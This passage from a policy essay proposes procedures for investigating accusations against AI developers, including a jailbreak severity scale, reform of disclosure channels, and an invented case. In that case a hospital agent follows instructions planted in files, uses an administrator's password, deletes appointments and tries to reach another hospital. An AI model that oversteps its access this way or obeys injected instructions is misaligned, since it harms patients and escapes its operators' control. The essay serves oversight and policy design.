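| Yearly limit | None | None | 20 in each country |
| Abusive requests | Accuser may have to pay | Accuser may have to pay, or lose rights for a time | No penalty in the article |
| Times used | None | None; not in force | None; only a draft |

The draft deals with reluctant accusers better than the chemical treaty does. The council can propose an inspection based on its own agency's analysis, so no state has to make a public accusation. Individuals who report in good faith can stay anonymous, and member states must protect them from retaliation and offer them asylum.

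Article X does less about dishonest accusers. Someone who lies doesn't qualify for the protection, but the article sets no penalty for a false report or a bad-faith request. The majority vote is some safeguard, since a forgery would have to convince most of the council. But under the institute's 2025 draft, the United States and China would start as the only members, and until others joined, either could block an inspection of its own sites. Adding the test ban treaty's penalties would be a simple improvement, though they would do little if the accuser could veto them.

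The limit of 20 protects a country from constant inspections, but weak requests count toward it as much as strong ones. If the council had approved 20 inspections by September, it would need another majority vote before it could look into a serious accusation in October. Both the accused and the accuser must also approve the inspectors. An accused state could use this to stall, though the draft tries to prevent that by having the agency keep lists of preapproved inspectors.

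### Grading a jailbreak

An arms inspector can often just check whether something banned is present, but an authority judging an AI model usually has to assess how dangerous a behaviour is, which leaves more room for exaggeration. After the Fable 5 order, Anthropic published a draft scale for jailbreaks that help with hacking, developed with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners. Testers score each jailbreak on four criteria.

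| Criterion | Low score | High score |
|---|---|---|
| Capability gain | Widely available tools, including weaker AI models, can already do the same | It speeds up the work even of experts |
| Breadth | It works on a single vulnerability | It works on many targets and kinds of attack |
| Ease of weaponisation | It takes skilled prompting and many retries | It works on the first or second try |
| Discoverability | It takes months of specialist work, or a trusted reporter keeps it secret | It is already public |

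The total gives a provisional level from CJS-0 (informational) to CJS-4 (critical), and each level is meant to be several times more serious than the one below. A jailbreak with no capability gain stays at CJS-0 regardless of its other scores. The graders can raise the provisional level, for example if nobody can fix the problem soon, but they can't lower it.

The capability score depends on the date. One of Anthropic's examples is a hypothetical jailbreak that makes a model find Log4Shell, a flaw in widely used software that became public in December 2021. The jailbreak would have been serious then but would score zero today, because every security scanner detects the flaw.

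The scale is most useful against inflated findings, since the graders have to say what a jailbreak adds to existing tools. It also helps with provoked ones if the complainant hands over the full record of attempts. A rival that hid a month of failures would make the jailbreak look easier and get a higher score. The scale doesn't help with fabricated or staged incidents, because it assumes the model did what the report describes. A rival could also raise a low score by publishing the technique, since discoverability counts toward the score. The danger would then be real, but the authority should note who caused it.

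An obvious objection to the scale is that developers wrote it themselves. If graders accepted Anthropic's comparison with other models, Amazon's finding about Fable 5 would have scored zero on capability gain and been rated CJS-0. Anthropic, whose model the government had stopped, would then have helped write a scale on which the finding barely counted. Amazon's involvement makes the scale harder to dismiss as self-serving, since its researchers made the finding. But Amazon, Microsoft and Google have all invested in Anthropic, and they sell models that the scale could be used to judge.

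The baseline matters more than who drafted it. If a jailbreak's severity is measured against existing tools, it falls whenever another company releases an equally capable model, even though victims of an attack would be no better off. A scale used to order halts would also need an absolute measure of harm, and someone other than the accused developer would have to apply it.

### Where researchers can report a jailbreak

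Developers also grade most of the reports they receive. In *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here's How to Fix It*, Barton-Cooper and Gleave (2026) examine how developers handle jailbreak reports. Gleave runs FAR.AI, the nonprofit that tested four models' safeguards in July. They found that only OpenAI and Anthropic offered any concrete way to report a jailbreak. For jailbreaks that help with chemical or biological weapons, both companies make researchers sign agreements that can stop them from ever publishing their findings. In October 2025, Barton-Cooper emailed SpaceXAI, which makes Grok, about a universal jailbreak, with redacted evidence that it gave instructions for a chemical weapon, and received only an automated reply.

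Poor reporting channels make manipulation harder to spot. When honest researchers can report only through social media or an official they happen to know, a rival who does the same looks no different from them. If a good channel existed, an authority could ask why a complainant hadn't used it.

Barton-Cooper and Gleave want developers to publish their grading rules and let an independent expert hear appeals. If a developer overrode the expert, its leadership would have to approve the decision and include it in published statistics. They also want secrecy agreements to let researchers report a fault to governments and to other developers whose models share it.

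In the longer term they propose a clearinghouse run by a third party. It would check submitters' identities, grade reports on one standard, and notify every affected developer and the relevant government bodies at once, under a temporary embargo. Computer security has had something similar since 1988 in CERT/CC, which coordinates fixes between companies. In July 2026 researchers from six universities released FLARE-AI, a tool that sends reports about AI systems to CERT/CC.

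A clearinghouse would make it harder to use a common fault against one company, because every company with the fault would hear about it. Its statistics would also show whether the accused model was unusual. But it would do little about a staged incident, which may involve no jailbreak. The participating developers would pay the bounties, so a company that disliked a grade could threaten to leave. And because the clearinghouse would alert governments, a rival could use it to make an exaggerated report look official unless the graders caught the exaggeration.

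### What investigators need

A serious incident takes more than a severity score to understand. After the Hugging Face attack, METR, which later helped investigate it, set out what independent investigators would need, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*:

- the ability to run every model involved and try to reproduce the behaviour in similar situations
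- complete transcripts, or the environments in which the incident happened
- interviews with staff
- automated searches of the training data, to see how often similar incidents occurred during training
- for the most thorough inquiries, versions of the model trained without certain data, to see whether that data caused the behaviour

METR wants to learn whether the model tried to deceive people, whether it might have gone further in other circumstances, and whether the developer's planned fix would address the cause. METR has good reason to look for causes in training, because it had already documented 44 incidents in which AI agents from major developers acted against their users' intentions.

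These questions are mostly about why a model misbehaved. To find out whether somebody arranged the misbehaviour, investigators would also need to know who had access to the customer's systems, and to see the complainant's own record of attempts and any payments between the people involved. METR acknowledges that a full inquiry could take weeks or months, and suggests a narrower one first to establish basic facts. That first inquiry has to be good enough to decide what happens to the product until the full one is finished.

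### One accusation, step by step

In this invented example, a competitor of Larkfield reports to the authority that a Larkfield agent at a hospital used an administrator's password to delete a week of appointments, then tried to log in to a second hospital. The competitor attaches logs and asks for a halt on sales. The authority doesn't know that the competitor paid a contractor to arrange the incident, and if the report is true, other hospitals may be at risk.

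**The authority preserves the records.** Within hours, it orders Larkfield, both hospitals, the contractor and the competitor to keep their logs and messages, and Larkfield to keep the exact version of the agent. This takes little effort and has to come first, because anyone with something to hide may start deleting records. If the parties keep tamper-evident logs, investigators can tell whether anyone has edited them. In this case the logs are genuine, and they show the agent deleting the appointments.

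**The authority asks the complainant to disclose its interests.** The competitor states that it sells a rival product and when it heard about the incident, but leaves out the payment. The authority doesn't notice the omission, but it now has a false statement on file. It acts without waiting for the disclosure form. It would also accept a report from an anonymous nurse afraid of losing her job, although it would need other evidence before relying on it.

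**The authority first takes a limited measure.** For a less urgent complaint, this step would come after the tests and the hearing. Because the agent may be spreading between hospitals, the authority acts that evening, after giving Larkfield an hour to object by phone. It bars Larkfield's agents from using stored passwords or deleting records in hospitals, but everything else stays on sale. If this costs Larkfield a tenth of what a full halt on sales would, the competitor gains about $1.4 million over two weeks. Engineering the incident costs the competitor $15 million on average, including the expected penalty, so the plan loses money even though the authority acted on the complaint.

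To reproduce the event, the authority's engineers rebuild the hospital's set-up from Tuesday to Thursday and run the preserved agent 1,000 times. It deletes the appointments in 900 runs with all the contractor's files in place, and in none without them. This is strong evidence that the files caused the incident, though not that the contractor meant them to.

Even a test with no failures would not have cleared Larkfield. An agent that never fails in 1,000 runs could still fail up to about 30 times a day if it does 10,000 hospital jobs daily. A rare but real fault can look like a fabrication, so investigators have to check the logs before concluding that the complainant invented it.

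The engineers run a comparison test by putting three other companies' agents, including the competitor's, through the same set-up. They add their own variations because the complainant chose the original scenario. The competitor's agent deletes the appointments in 850 runs. Larkfield's agent does obey instructions in files it shouldn't trust, but its rivals share this weakness, so halting Larkfield alone would send hospitals to a product that is about as bad. However, testing the complainant's product every time would discourage companies from reporting faults that their own products share. To avoid this, the authority could be more lenient with a company that admitted from the start that its product had the same fault.

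**Hearing the developer.** Larkfield received the complaint on Monday evening, so by Friday it has had more than the 72 hours that the test ban treaty gives an accused state. Larkfield shows when the contractor added the files and that no hospital manager had asked for them. It would deny the incident whether or not it was at fault, so the authority checks its account against the hospital's own records. The competitor may comment on the findings but doesn't see Larkfield's logs, which could contain trade secrets. The chemical treaty also limits the accuser's access, allowing it to send an observer only if the accused state agrees, and any refusal is noted in the report.

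**Review by a fixed date.** The first measure lapses after 14 days unless the authority writes down why it should continue. In this case, the authority lifts it on the tenth day, once Larkfield has stopped its agents from obeying such files, and gives the other companies a deadline to do the same. The authority still doesn't know who paid the contractor. The bank records may take months, but that inquiry doesn't require restricting Larkfield.

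Before any accusation, the authority has to decide how many test runs it will do and what failure rate is acceptable. Daley describes how opponents of a nuclear test ban used real uncertainty about hidden explosions to insist that any remaining risk ruled out a treaty. Similarly, the competitor could keep proposing new scenarios and say that Larkfield hadn't passed them. Daley suggests testing such doubts under threat models that everyone has agreed on beforehand, with disclosed funding and independent replication.

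| Step | Catches | Misses | Danger of delay if the accusation is true |
|---|---|---|---|
| Preserve | Fabricated, if someone else's records survive; some traces of staging | Inflated | Evidence disappears |
| Disclose | Staged and provoked, if the complainant is truthful or the authority can later prove a lie | Foreign and anonymous complainants who lie | Serious if the authority waits for the form |
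| First measure | Nothing, but it reduces the gain from all four forms | All four | The greatest, since the harm continues |
| Reproduce | Staged, often; fabricated, with help from the logs | Inflated | Small if a first measure is in place |
| Compare | Inflated, and provoked failures that any model would show | Staged and fabricated | Small, unless officials treat a shared fault as harmless |
| Hear | Fabricated and staged | Inflated, where experts disagree | Serious if it must come before the first measure |
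| Review | Mistakes made in the first days | Whoever paid for the incident | The measure may lapse too early |

The order of the steps should depend on what the complainant alleges. If the alleged harm were irreversible, such as help with making a pathogen, the authority would have to stop the agent before doing anything else. For a narrow jailbreak, it could reasonably finish the tests and the hearing before restricting anything, because a week's delay would expose few people to new danger.

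Even a limited measure can do serious damage if the accusation becomes public. Hospitals may cancel their contracts before the authority has run any tests, and short sellers can profit from the headline alone. Keeping the accusation confidential for the first few days would help, but hospitals need a warning if the danger is real. The authority could tell customers privately what to switch off and publish its reasons at the review.

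### Who would do the work

A procedure like this needs people who understand frontier models. According to Andersson Sundén and colleagues, inspectors at the chemical and nuclear agencies earn $80,000 to $130,000 a year, while senior engineers working on frontier AI may earn between $500,000 and $3 million. At those rates, 12 engineers working for two weeks would cost between about $230,000 and $1.4 million. That is much less than the loss from a wrongful halt that gives a competitor $100 million, but a full inquiry into each of 100 complaints a year would cost between $23 million and $140 million in salaries alone.

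Deutsch (2026) reported in *US arrears leave chemical weapons watchdog facing budget crisis* that a quarter of the OPCW's annual budget of €83 million (about $91 million) was missing in November 2026, largely because the United States hadn't paid. The agency warned that it might have to pause the destruction of banned weapons in Syria. It also limits inspectors to seven years in the job, which it found made it harder to keep the skills that unusual missions require, though it may now rehire some inspectors.

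An authority for AI would therefore have to sort complaints quickly and save the full procedure for the few that alleged serious harm or asked for a broad halt. Preserving records and requiring disclosure are cheap enough to do every time. Charging complainants for inquiries into abusive reports, as both treaties allow, would recover some of the cost. Charging everyone a fee would mainly deter complainants like the nurse.
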